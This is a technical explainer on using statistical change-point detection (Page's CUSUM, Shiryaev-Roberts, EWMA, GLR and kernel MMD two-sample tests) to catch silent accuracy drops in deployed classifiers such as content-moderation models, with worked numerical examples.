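# Change-point detection as a way to spot failures in deployed classifiers

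## How can the queries sent to a deployed classifier change?

Change-point detection is the branch of statistics that detects, as observations arrive, when the process behind them has changed. Its methods come from industrial quality control, where the statistician E. S. Page published a founding method in 1954, and have since spread to fields such as obstetrics. Frisen (2002), in *Statistical Surveillance. Optimality and Methods*, gives the example of monitoring a foetal heartbeat, where staff must notice an abnormality soon enough for a Caesarean section to help. Companies that run machine-learning classifiers have a similar need, because the requests to a classifier change over time and its answers may get worse without anybody noticing.

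A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A moderation classifier, for example, sorts posts by whether they break a platform's rules. Most classifiers compute a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each class, then pick the class with the highest score or apply a cut-off such as 0.5. Developers train the classifier on labelled examples (inputs paired with the right answers), test it on other labelled examples and then deploy it. The queries it receives after that are unlabelled. The query distribution is how likely each kind of input is to arrive at a given time. A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train or test the classifier and the data it now receives.

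### Why failures are silent

A classifier returns an answer even when it receives input it cannot handle, whereas ordinary software often stops with an error message. Machine-learning systems therefore "tend to fail silently", as Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton wrote in *Failing Loudly* (2018). Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, gives the example of a safety classifier whose accuracy slips from 95% to 80%. No error signal appears until correct labels come in, and a periodic offline check may find the problem only after days or weeks.

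*A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) distinguishes labels that arrive at once, late or never. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls the wait for labels a "blind period" and puts it at days or weeks for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims and sometimes years for clinical predictions. When a bank uses a classifier to decide on loans, it finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Accuracy computed on accepted applicants alone can therefore be biased, as Prati and de Faria point out in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026). For content moderation at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, expert labels are costly and limited in supply, and content that breaks the rules is extremely rare, according to *Decision Quality Evaluation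 Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026).

A classifier's confidence scores can stay high when its accuracy falls. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers of toxic comments on embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents inputs internally. They then froze the classifiers and disturbed the embeddings of the test comments with random noise. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, about chance level on a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. Mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8. This happens because such a classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, then takes the class from the sum's sign and the confidence from its size. Random noise flips the sign of many sums without making them smaller. The noise stood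 in for an update of the underlying language model, and the comments themselves did not change. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently, and the experiment does not show how often a change in queries would have the same effect.

An operator has plenty of unlabelled queries, along with the score and embedding of each. Change-point methods compare these with a reference sample of queries collected while the classifier was known to work. Leong froze the reference before monitoring began. If an operator keeps refreshing it with recent traffic, a slow change will enter the reference too and go undetected.

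### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for an input and y for its right answer. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of meeting that input with that answer, and it factorises in two equivalent ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

In the product p(x)p(y|x), p(x) is how often each input arrives and p(y|x) is the probability that y is the right answer for it. In p(y)p(x|y), p(y) is how common each class is and p(x|y) describes what members of the class look like. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, classify shifts by which of these four parts change and which stay the same.

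Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while p(y|x) stays fixed. González and colleagues give the example of a program that tracks opinions about a politician on Twitter. In 2017 Twitter doubled the maximum length of a tweet to 280 characters. The program began to receive longer tweets, but a tweet with a given wording was still as favourable or hostile as before.

Under label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. Suppose abusive posts rise from 5% to 20% of traffic in an election week but read the same as before. If a classifier misses 20% of abusive posts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, its error rate will rise from 2.9% to 5.6%, because more of the traffic now belongs to the class it handles worse. Prati and de Faria stress that accuracy changes with the class frequencies even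 when the classifier separates the classes as well as ever.

Less obviously, label shift can also make a classifier's scores miscalibrated. If an ambiguous phrase is ten times as common in abusive posts as in harmless ones, then by Bayes' rule, the chance that a post containing it is abusive rises from 34% to 71% when the share of abusive posts rises from 5% to 20%. The definition of abuse is the same, but p(y|x) has changed for this input, so a score that matched the old probability is now too low. González and colleagues note that such scores need recalibration before anyone can rely on them again.

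Concept shift is a change in the right answer for a given input. Content moderation offers clear examples because a platform can rewrite its rules overnight. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, labelled by four levels of risk, and 10,000 of them received different labels after a policy change. A classifier that labelled every post correctly under the old policy would have been wrong on a fifth of them under the new one. Pinterest measures such changes directly by having experts relabel the same set of content under the new guidelines, and Tian and colleagues chart how many items move from one label to another. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports a similar problem in image filters, where existing models often recognise risky content but do not follow the changed rules.

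The names for these changes vary widely between authors. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) uses "concept drift" for any change in p(x, y), "virtual drift" for covariate shift and "real drift" for a change in p(y|x). The categories can also overlap. If two classes never resemble each other, a change in their frequencies alters p(x) but not p(y|x), so it fits the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift.

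For monitoring, the important difference between these shifts is how visible they are without labels. Solozobov lists covariate shift as visible in the inputs, label shift as partly visible, and concept shift as invisible until outcomes arrive. In an experiment on about 590,000 card transactions, monitors that used no labels caught every covariate shift that Solozobov injected but missed the concept shift that left the inputs unchanged.

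### A moderation classifier with 10,000 queries a day

A made-up case will serve for the rest of the discussion. A moderation classifier receives 10,000 posts a day. Most are routine, and it errs on 3% of those. A rare kind, say posts in coded slang, makes up 2% of traffic, and on these it errs 60% of the time. If r is the share of the rare kind, the overall error rate is

0.03(1 − r) + 0.60r = 0.03 + 0.57r

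When the rare kind of post grows from 2% to 10% of traffic, the error rate rises from 4.1% to 8.7%, even though the classifier and its accuracy on each kind of post stay the same.

| Situation | Posts per day | Errors per day | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9,800 routine, 200 rare | 414 | 4.1% |
| Rare kind grows | 9,000 routine, 1,000 rare | 870 | 8.7% |
| Easy kind appears and grows | 6,860 routine, 140 rare, 3,000 easy | 305 | 3.0% |
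| Policy changes | 9,800 routine, 200 rare | 884 | 8.8% |

The growth of the rare kind is a covariate shift that González and colleagues call local, because one hidden subgroup expands while the rest of the population stays the same. If the platform has set its tolerance for errors at, say, 6%, the shift is also harmful, meaning that it raises the error rate beyond that tolerance. Such a change is easy to overlook because more than nine-tenths of the traffic is of the same kind as before. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) warn in *DriftGuard* that when users adopt coded language and pick new targets, the text as a whole may drift only modestly while a toxicity classifier misses more and more abuse. The classifier may also pass a coded insult with high confidence. Such an error is called an unknown unknown because it cannot be detected from the classifier's own scores.

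If reviewers label 100 random posts a day by hand, they should find about four errors a day before the change and about nine after it. But even with the old mix, they will find eight or more errors on roughly one day in eighteen, so a single day with that many errors is weak evidence that the mix has changed.

In the third row of the table, an easy kind of post, perhaps one-word thank-yous, grows from nothing to 30% of traffic, and the classifier errs on only 0.5% of these posts. This changes the query distribution much more than the growth of coded slang does, but the error rate falls. A detector that reacts to any change in the inputs would correctly raise an alarm here, although the operator would have nothing to repair.

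In the last row, the posts stay the same but the rules change. Suppose 500 of the routine posts each day are of a type that the old policy allowed and the new one forbids. Under the old policy, the classifier passed 485 of them correctly and flagged 15 by mistake. It still makes the same decisions, but the 485 are now the mistakes. The error rate is slightly higher than with the coded slang, yet the inputs, embeddings and scores have the same distributions as the day before, so no method that monitors only these can detect the change.

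### Sudden, gradual and recurring changes

The rare kind might jump to 10% overnight, after a popular account has taught its followers the slang, or it might rise by a tenth of a percentage point a day and take 80 days to reach 10%. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) measures this difference by width, the number of observations between the start of a change and its completion, which is zero for a sudden change. A sudden change has a single change point, the moment at which the distribution of the stream changes. In a gradual change, old and new patterns coexist while the new ones slowly take over.

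The slow change is harder to detect. Each day's 10,000 posts include ten more coded posts than the day before and produce about six more errors, so any two neighbouring days look alike. Comparing each day with a fixed reference sample will eventually reveal the trend, but comparing it only with the previous day never will.

Some changes recur. Khan and Sadaoui give holiday shopping as an example, and moderation traffic may well differ between weekdays and weekends. A platform that took its reference sample from Tuesdays and Wednesdays could get an alarm every Saturday. Each alarm would be statistically justified but would only reflect the regular weekly pattern. The usual remedy is a reference sample that covers the whole cycle.

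### Checking a record and watching a stream

An analyst with a finished record, such as last year's queries, can use all of it at once. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) describes one method, which splits the record at every possible moment, compares the parts before and after each split, and places the change point where they differ most, provided they differ enough. A live monitor has only the queries received so far, and must decide with every new query or batch whether to raise an alarm.

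Either way the analyst needs some standard for "enough". A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, here that nothing has changed and the new queries come from the same distribution as the reference sample. Say the classifier flagged 5% of the reference posts, which would make 500 a day, and today it flagged 560. If the null hypothesis holds and posts arrive independently of one another, chance alone will produce 560 or more on about three days in a thousand. That probability, 0.003, is the p-value: how likely a result at least this extreme would be if nothing had changed. (A count is a single number. For whole sets of texts or images the tester needs a distance between distributions, such as the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD.)

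The platform might raise an alarm whenever the p-value drops below 0.01. If nothing has changed, each daily test then has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, and the chance of at least one over 30 days is 26%. People who monitor streams therefore prefer to use the average run length, which is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. Here it is 100 days, or a million queries. The detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. *CHASM* (2026) measures a detector's speed by the average run length and the average detection delay. *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026), which traces both measures to Page's 1954 paper, counts the delay only in cases where no false alarm came first.

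Average run lengths can mislead because run lengths are often very skewed, as Frisen points out. In the example, half of all first false alarms come within 69 days, and a few take most of a year. Frisen also objects to the custom of measuring the delay only for a change that is present from the first observation. To show the problem, Frisen constructed a rule that can raise an alarm after the first observation and otherwise waits until a preset date, when it raises one regardless of the data. The rule does as well as any rule can by the customary measure, but it is useless for detecting a change that comes on the second day.

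A stricter threshold makes false alarms rarer but true alarms later, and *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) treats this trade-off as the central problem in designing a detector. How long a delay lasts depends on how often observations arrive. Sixty observations take two months at one a day, but only a second at 60 a second. On the moderation platform, each day between the jump in coded slang and the alarm adds 456 wrong decisions. Page devised the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to catch lasting changes of this sort quickly.

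## How does Page's cumulative sum detect a lasting change?

Page's method grew out of factory inspection, where the standard tool was the control chart Walter Shewhart introduced in the 1920s. An inspector measures a sample of N items at regular intervals and raises an alarm if its average exceeds μ + κσ/√N, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a healthy process and κ sets how rare false alarms are. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* calls this chart one of the oldest and best-known methods of continuous inspection.

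The chart's weakness is that the inspector judges each sample alone. Suppose single measurements come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An average run length of 1,000 requires a limit of 3.09, which a healthy measurement exceeds once in 1,000 times. If the mean then rises to 1 for good, a measurement exceeds the limit with a probability of only 0.018, so the alarm takes about 55 measurements on average. Those measurements average 1 instead of 0, but the inspector doesn't use this because he discards each one after checking it. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* calls the problem "information loss". The problem hardly matters when a change is large. If the mean jumps to 3, the alarm takes about two measurements on average.

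As partial remedies, inspectors could raise an alarm when several samples in a short period crossed a lower limit, or take larger samples, which reveal smaller shifts but delay the alarm for large ones. In 1954, Page proposed keeping a running total of the evidence.

### The recursion

Suppose the observations have probability density f₀ before the change and f₁ after it, and that both are known. The ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) is how much more likely an observation x is under the new distribution than under the old. Its logarithm is positive if x favours a change and negative if x speaks against one, and the logarithms of independent observations add up. CUSUM starts from Z₀ = 0 and computes

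Zₙ = max(0, Zₙ₋₁ + log f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ))

with an alarm as soon as Zₙ reaches a threshold h.

Before the change, the total drifts downwards. The average of f₁(x)/f₀(x) under f₀ is 1, and the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so the mean increment is at most log 1 = 0, and it is strictly negative whenever the two distributions differ. After the change, the mean increment is positive and equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀, written D below, a standard measure of how easily observations from f₁ can be told apart from those from f₀.

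The reset at zero stops old evidence from masking a new change. If the mean increment before the change is −0.5, a total without a reset will be near −500 after 1,000 healthy observations. If the mean increment afterwards is +0.5, the total will take about 1,000 more observations to return to zero. With the reset, the total is at zero or higher whenever the change comes.

Page developed this rule from Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which adds up the same logarithms until the total reaches either an upper threshold, deciding for f₁, or a lower one, deciding for f₀. Page restarted the test every time it ended in favour of f₀ and suggested, on intuition, setting the lower threshold to zero. Later proofs showed that this was the best choice. Estimating the unknown change point leads to the same rule. Zₙ is then the largest total from any starting point up to now, or zero if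 all the totals are negative.

### A worked example

For a mean that moves from 0 to 1 with unit variance, the increment is

log f₁(x)/f₀(x) = x²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = x − 0.5

so the drift is −0.5 before the change and +0.5 after it. In the made-up series below, the mean changes just before the fifth observation, and the threshold is h = log 1000 = 6.9.

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
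|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xₙ | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| xₙ − 0.5 | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.3 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Zₙ | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 7.4 |

The alarm comes at the fifteenth observation, the eleventh since the change. No observation comes near 3.09, so a Shewhart chart would not yet have raised an alarm.

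CUSUM can also detect changes that leave the mean the same. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* gives an example in which the mean stays at 1 and the variance rises from 1 to 4. The increment for an observation x is 3(x − 1)²/8 − log 2, which is positive when x is far enough from the mean on either side. With a threshold of 10, the alarm came 12 observations after the change.

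### How often false alarms come, and how late true ones

A threshold of h guarantees an average run length of at least eʰ, which is 1,000 observations for h = log 1000. This holds because f₁(x)/f₀(x) averages 1 as long as nothing has changed. The product of these ratios from any given starting point therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who stakes 1 in a fair game, and it has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. A false alarm requires the product from some starting point to reach 1,000, and on average at least 1,000 starting points pass before this happens.

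The delay is roughly h divided by the drift after the change, here 6.9/0.5, or about 14 observations. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* also proves an upper limit on the worst-case average delay:

delay ≤ h/D + E₁[(ℓ⁺)²]/D²

where ℓ is the increment, ℓ⁺ is ℓ with negative values replaced by zero, and E₁ denotes an average under f₁. In the example the second term comes to about 4, so the average delay is at most 18.

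Page showed that the exact average run length solves an integral equation, which generally has no closed-form solution. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, solved such equations numerically for this example. An average run length of 1,000 needs a threshold of only 5.07, at which the delay is 10.25 observations. Interpolating between their results gives a run length of about 6,300 and a delay of about 14 for a threshold of 6.9. The threshold set by the guarantee is therefore safe but higher than necessary, which lengthens the delay, and the excess grows as the shift gets smaller. For a shift of 0.1, a run length of 1,000 needs eʰ to be only 7.2. An operator with plenty of reference data can do better by simulating the detector on that data and lowering the threshold until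 false alarms reach the highest acceptable rate.

The run length before a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. Moustakides and colleagues calculated that making false alarms ten times rarer, from one in 1,000 observations to one in 10,000, adds fewer than five observations to the delay.

If a classifier receives 10,000 queries a day and every query counts as an observation, an average run length of 1,000 means ten false alarms a day. To guarantee the million queries between false alarms that the daily test in the previous section achieved, the operator would set h = log 1,000,000 = 13.8. This would double the delay to about 28 queries, or four minutes.

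The four-minute delay is for a shift of a full standard deviation, far larger than most changes in traffic produce. If the moderation platform had a perfect marker for coded slang and wanted to detect a rise from 2% to 10% of posts, each coded post would add log 5 = 1.61 to the total and each other post would subtract 0.085, so 19 ordinary posts would cancel one coded post. D would then be 0.084, and the delay would be about 164 posts, or 24 minutes.

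No such marker exists, but the platform has reviewers who label 100 random posts a day, and it could run CUSUM on whether the classifier got each one right. The error rate rises from 4.1% to 8.7%, so each error adds 0.74 and each correct answer subtracts 0.049. With a threshold that guarantees 100 days between false alarms, the alarm takes about 460 labels, or between four and five days. Setting the threshold by simulation would shorten the delay, but labels arrive so slowly that detection would still take days.

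### In what sense CUSUM is optimal

No rule can be fastest for every possible change point, so optimality has to be defined for a specific measure of delay. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, used the worst case, which is a rule's largest average delay over all possible change times and all histories of observations before the change. The best rule minimizes this delay among all rules with at least the required average run length.

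CUSUM's average delay is longest when the total is at zero as the change comes, because the total can never be lower. The total also starts at zero, so the worst-case delay equals the average delay for a change that is present from the first observation. Frisen's objection to measuring delay that way therefore does not apply to CUSUM. Frisen's rule with the preset alarm date does very badly by Lorden's criterion, which also covers a change on the second day.

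Lorden proved that CUSUM is optimal in the limit of very rare false alarms. In that limit, its delay approaches the logarithm of the average run length, divided by D, and no other rule can do better. Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that CUSUM is exactly optimal even outside that limit, meaning that for any average run length, no rule has a smaller worst-case delay.

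This is a strong result for a method that Page found by intuition, but it requires f₀ and f₁ to be known and the observations to be independent. Lorden's criterion is also pessimistic. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* describes Moshe Pollak's alternative, which still takes the worst change point but averages over the histories that led to no false alarm. CUSUM has the same delay under both criteria, but it is exactly optimal only under Lorden's.

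### Two rivals

The Shiryaev-Roberts rule, which dates from the 1960s, uses the same likelihood ratios but adds up the evidence for all possible starting points, where CUSUM keeps only the best. It computes

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ)

from R₀ = 0 and raises an alarm when Rₙ reaches a threshold. It is the limiting case of a Bayesian rule, which raises an alarm when the probability that a change has already happened is high enough. The limit arises when a change is equally likely at every step and that likelihood shrinks towards zero.

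Shiryaev-Roberts has its own optimality property. If the change lies far in the future, and the operator investigates each false alarm and restarts the detector until the real change arrives, no rule with the same average run length has a shorter average delay. The table gives the delays that Moustakides and colleagues computed for an average run length of 1,000, with the Shewhart chart added for comparison.

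| Mean after the change | Shewhart | CUSUM, worst case | Shiryaev-Roberts, worst case | CUSUM, distant change | Shiryaev-Roberts, distant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 209 | 30.6 | 34.1 | 28.0 | 27.4 |
| 0.1 | 717 | 243 | 299 | 206 | 194 |
| 0.01 | 967 | 819 | 955 | 683 | 485 |

The two rules barely differ for shifts of half a standard deviation or more. In the last row, the delays approach the time between false alarms, so an alarm from any of these detectors would be weak evidence of a real change. A monitor on a deployed classifier may well raise many false alarms before a real change occurs, so the distant-change columns probably describe its situation better than the worst case. Frisen notes another practical advantage of Shiryaev-Roberts, which is that the probability that an alarm is genuine stays roughly constant over time. An operator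 can therefore treat an alarm in the first week the same way as one in the tenth month.

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is simpler and does not need f₁ at all. It updates an average by

Aₙ = λxₙ + (1 − λ)Aₙ₋₁

and raises an alarm when Aₙ strays too far from the baseline. With λ = 0.1, the newest observation has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, the one before that 0.081, and so on. Setting λ = 1 gives the Shewhart chart, and a λ near zero gives all past observations almost equal weight. In Frisen's analysis, a well-chosen λ makes EWMA nearly as fast as the full likelihood-ratio method for small and moderate shifts but much slower for large ones. For a shift of one standard deviation and a change that is unlikely at any given step, the recommended λ is about 0.39.

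EWMA also lacks CUSUM's floor, so its average can be below zero when a change comes, which delays the alarm. With λ = 0.1, an alarm limit of 0.69 is about three standard deviations of the average. If the mean shifts to 1 and each observation equals the new mean, the average takes about 11 observations to rise from zero to the limit. If it starts at −0.4 by chance, it takes about 14.

### When nobody knows what the change will look like

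The operator of a moderation classifier can estimate f₀ from a reference sample, but not f₁, which describes a change that has not happened yet. Operators usually pick a shift δ and run CUSUM as if the true shift were δ. In the normal example, the increment becomes δ(x − δ/2), and the drift after a shift of actual size m is δ(m − δ/2), which is negative if m is less than half of δ.

Guessing too high a value for δ delays detection more than guessing too low. Take δ = 1 and h = 13.8. If the mean really rises to 2, the delay is about 9 observations, compared with 7 for a CUSUM designed for that shift. If the mean rises only to 0.4, the total still drifts downwards and reaches the threshold only through a chance run of high values. David Siegmund's standard approximation gives a delay of about 800 observations, compared with roughly 170 for a CUSUM designed for 0.4. *Change Detection Algorithms*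 lists three reasonable choices of δ: the smallest shift of interest, the most likely one, and the one that would do the most harm if missed. Granjon (2014), in *The CUSUM algorithm*, recommends the smallest when several sizes are possible, which fits these figures.

A CUSUM designed for an increase does not react to a decrease, so Page proposed running two in parallel, one for each direction. CUSUMs designed for different sizes of shift can also run in parallel. With four of them, raising each threshold by log 4 ≈ 1.4 preserves the guarantee on the run length and only slightly increases the delay in detecting a shift near one of the four sizes.

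The generalised likelihood ratio, or GLR, takes this to its conclusion by trying every possible size of shift. At each step it searches over all starting points and, for each of them, uses the f₁ that best fits the observations since then. For a normal mean with baseline 0 and unit variance, the best-fitting mean is the average since the starting point k, and the statistic is

Gₙ = max over k of (xₖ + … + xₙ)² / (2(n − k + 1))

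In the worked example, the eleven observations since the change add up to 12.9, so the GLR statistic is 12.9²/22 = 7.6, slightly above CUSUM's 7.4. Fitting the shift size to the data also raises the statistic when nothing has changed, so GLR needs a higher threshold for the same run length. This adds only modestly to the delay. *Quickest Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams Using the James-Stein Estimator* (2024) notes that as false alarms become rare, the leading term of GLR's delay matches that of the optimal CUSUM for every possible shift, even though GLR isn't given the shift in advance.

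GLR also takes more computation. CUSUM needs only the previous total, but GLR has to reconsider a growing number of starting points each time a new observation arrives. A computer can easily check 10,000 starting points for each of 10,000 daily queries, so Granjon's conclusion that GLR cannot be used online is too strong for a stream of single numbers. For longer streams, *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes a version from 1976 that considers only starting points within a recent window of fixed length. The window has to be long enough to detect the smallest shift of interest. At h = 13.8, a shift of 0.1 takes nearly 2,800 observations to build up enough evidence, and a window of 500 would keep dropping the earlier observations.

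Another approach averages the likelihood ratio over possible shifts, weighting each by how plausible it is. In general, this average has no simple recursion either.

### Estimated baselines and correlated observations

Errors in f₀ are less obvious than errors in f₁ but can do as much damage. Granjon simulated a mean that rose from 0 to 1 after 1,000 observations and ran CUSUM with a threshold of 100. When CUSUM was given the true baseline, the alarm came 201 observations after the change. When it estimated the baseline mean and variance from all the data so far, the alarm came after 278. This was a single simulated series, but the cause is general. Observations from after the change enter the estimate and pull it towards the new mean. By the time of the later alarm, more than a fifth of the data used in the estimate came from the new distribution.

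A frozen reference sample avoids this but preserves any error in the original estimate. A baseline estimated from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.1 standard deviations. If it is 0.1 too low, the downward drift before a change weakens from 0.5 to 0.4, and by Siegmund's approximation an average run length of 1,000 falls to about 440. If it is 0.1 too high, the run length rises to about 2,500 and true alarms come later. With 10,000 reference observations, the typical error is 0.01 and the run length changes by less than a tenth.

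Observations are likely to be correlated on a moderation platform, where users repost one another and arguments run for hours. CUSUM adds up the log-likelihood ratios as if the observations were independent, so it counts repeated content as new evidence. In the extreme case where every observation arrives twice in a row, each increment counts double, which has the same effect as halving the threshold. At h = 6.9, the average run length then falls from about 6,300 observations to about 380.

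The classical remedy replaces f₀(xₙ) and f₁(xₙ) with the densities of xₙ given all earlier observations, so that an exact repeat adds nothing to the total. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* reports that this version of CUSUM is still optimal in the limit of rare false alarms, under some technical conditions. But the operator needs a model of how each observation depends on earlier ones, which is harder to obtain than f₀ alone.

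*E-detectors* (2022) relaxes these requirements further. It replaces the likelihood ratio with other non-negative factors whose average, given the past, is at most 1 as long as nothing has changed. The fair-game argument relies only on this property, so versions of both CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts keep their guaranteed run length even when the observations are dependent and neither distribution is fully known. Users still have to find suitable factors for their data.

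All these calculations used observations that were single numbers. The posts themselves are texts, and nobody can write down the probability density of a text before or after a change. The kernel version of CUSUM doesn't need these densities because it replaces the log-likelihood ratio with a comparison between new posts and a reference sample, based on the maximum mean discrepancy.

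## How does the kernel two-sample test compare two sets of queries?

CUSUM would require estimating the probability density of texts or images, which takes far more data than anyone can collect. The usual estimator puts a small bump on every observation and adds the bumps up. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues note in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012) that this estimator's error shrinks only as n^(−4/(4+d)), where n is the number of observations and d the number of dimensions. Halving the error therefore takes 2.4 times as much data in one dimension, 11 times as much in ten dimensions and 67 million times as much in 100. A neural network typically represents a post by several hundred numbers, each of which is a dimension.

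Gretton and colleagues skip the densities and measure the distance between two samples directly, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

### From similarities to a distance

Comparing two sets of posts by the average of one numerical feature, such as length, can miss changes that leave that average the same. Two distributions are identical if every bounded continuous function has the same average under both. But if two finite samples have no post in common, some such function equals 1 on each reference post and 0 on each new post, even if the underlying distribution hasn't changed. Gretton and colleagues therefore consider only functions that vary smoothly, and take the largest difference in averages among them.

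The choice of kernel determines which functions qualify. A kernel k(x, y) is a score for how similar two inputs are. The most common one is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how fast it falls. Kernels also exist for strings and graphs, so the inputs need not be lists of numbers. Every kernel comes with a feature map φ, which turns each input into a vector, possibly an infinitely long one, so that k(x, y) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y). The functions that qualify are the inner products of φ(x) with a fixed vector of length at most 1.

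The average of φ(x) over a distribution P is the mean embedding of P, written μ_P. (The embeddings inside a neural network are a different thing.) As a function, μ_P(t) is the average similarity between t and a random draw from P. The average of a qualifying function under P is the inner product of its vector with μ_P. The difference in averages between P and Q is therefore largest for the vector that points from μ_Q towards μ_P, and it equals the distance between the two mean embeddings. Squaring this distance gives

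MMD² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, y and y′ are independent draws from Q, and E denotes an average. In words, MMD² is the average similarity within each distribution, summed over the two, minus twice the average similarity between them.

The function with the largest difference is called the witness function. Up to scale, it equals μ_P(t) − μ_Q(t), so it is positive around inputs that are more common under P and negative around those more common under Q. Gretton and colleagues illustrate it with a normal distribution as P and a Laplace distribution as Q, both with the same mean and variance. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, so the witness function is negative at the centre and in the tails, and positive in between. On the moderation platform, new posts with strongly negative values would be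 more typical of the new traffic than of the reference sample, so an operator could read those first to find out what had changed.

### Which kernels can detect every difference

With the kernel k(x, y) = xy, MMD is the difference between the two means, so it is zero for any two distributions with the same mean. A polynomial kernel of degree two also compares variances, but Gretton and colleagues point out that it cannot distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance and differ in how heavy their tails are. A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel and most other commonly used kernels are characteristic, according to *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool* (2026).

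The reason is easiest to see in terms of frequencies. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, write MMD for any kernel that depends only on x − y as

MMD² = ∫ s(w) |Φ_P(w) − Φ_Q(w)|² dw

Here Φ_P(w) is the average of a wave of frequency w under P, and s(w) is a weight that depends on the kernel. The averages at all frequencies determine a distribution. For the Gaussian kernel, s(w) is positive at every frequency, so the integral is zero only if P and Q have the same average at every frequency. But s(w) falls off quickly at high frequencies, and faster for a wider kernel. Differences in fine detail therefore add little to MMD, and a test needs a lot of data to detect them.

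### A calculation with four numbers

In practice the operator has samples, not distributions, and replaces each average in the formula with an average over pairs. Take the reference sample {0, 1}, the new sample {2, 3} and the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1. The similarity is 0.607 for numbers one apart, 0.135 for numbers two apart and 0.011 for numbers three apart. Each sample contains one pair, with similarity 0.607. The four pairs across the samples have similarities 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, which average 0.222. The estimate is

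0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 = 0.77

This estimator is unbiased, so its average over many pairs of samples approaches the true MMD². It can be negative for a single pair of samples, although the true value cannot. If the operator also counted the similarity of each number with itself, which is always 1, the estimate would rise to 1.16. That version is biased upwards, with a positive average even when the two distributions are the same.

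### Thresholds from shuffled labels

Whether 0.77 is large depends on the kernel. With σ = 10, the same four numbers give 0.034, and according to *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026), values of MMD² from different kernels are not comparable. The operator needs to know which values chance alone would produce with this kernel and these sample sizes.

A permutation test checks whether the observed MMD² is larger than chance would explain. It pools the two samples, repeatedly divides the pool at random into groups of the original sizes, and computes MMD² for each division. If nothing has changed, the labels "reference" and "new" are arbitrary, and the actual division is no more likely than any other to give a large value. The p-value is the share of divisions whose MMD² is at least as large as the observed one. In the example, there are only three ways to divide the numbers into two pairs.

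| Division | Estimate of MMD² |
|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | 0.77 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | −0.12 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | −0.64 |

The actual division gives the largest of the three values, which would happen one time in three by chance, so the p-value is one third. It would still be one third if the new sample were {1000, 1001}. With three observations in each sample, there are ten possible divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. With four there are 35 divisions and the smallest p-value is 0.029, and with five there are 126 and it is 0.008. An operator who wants an alarm at p < 0.01 therefore needs at least five queries in each sample, however large the change.

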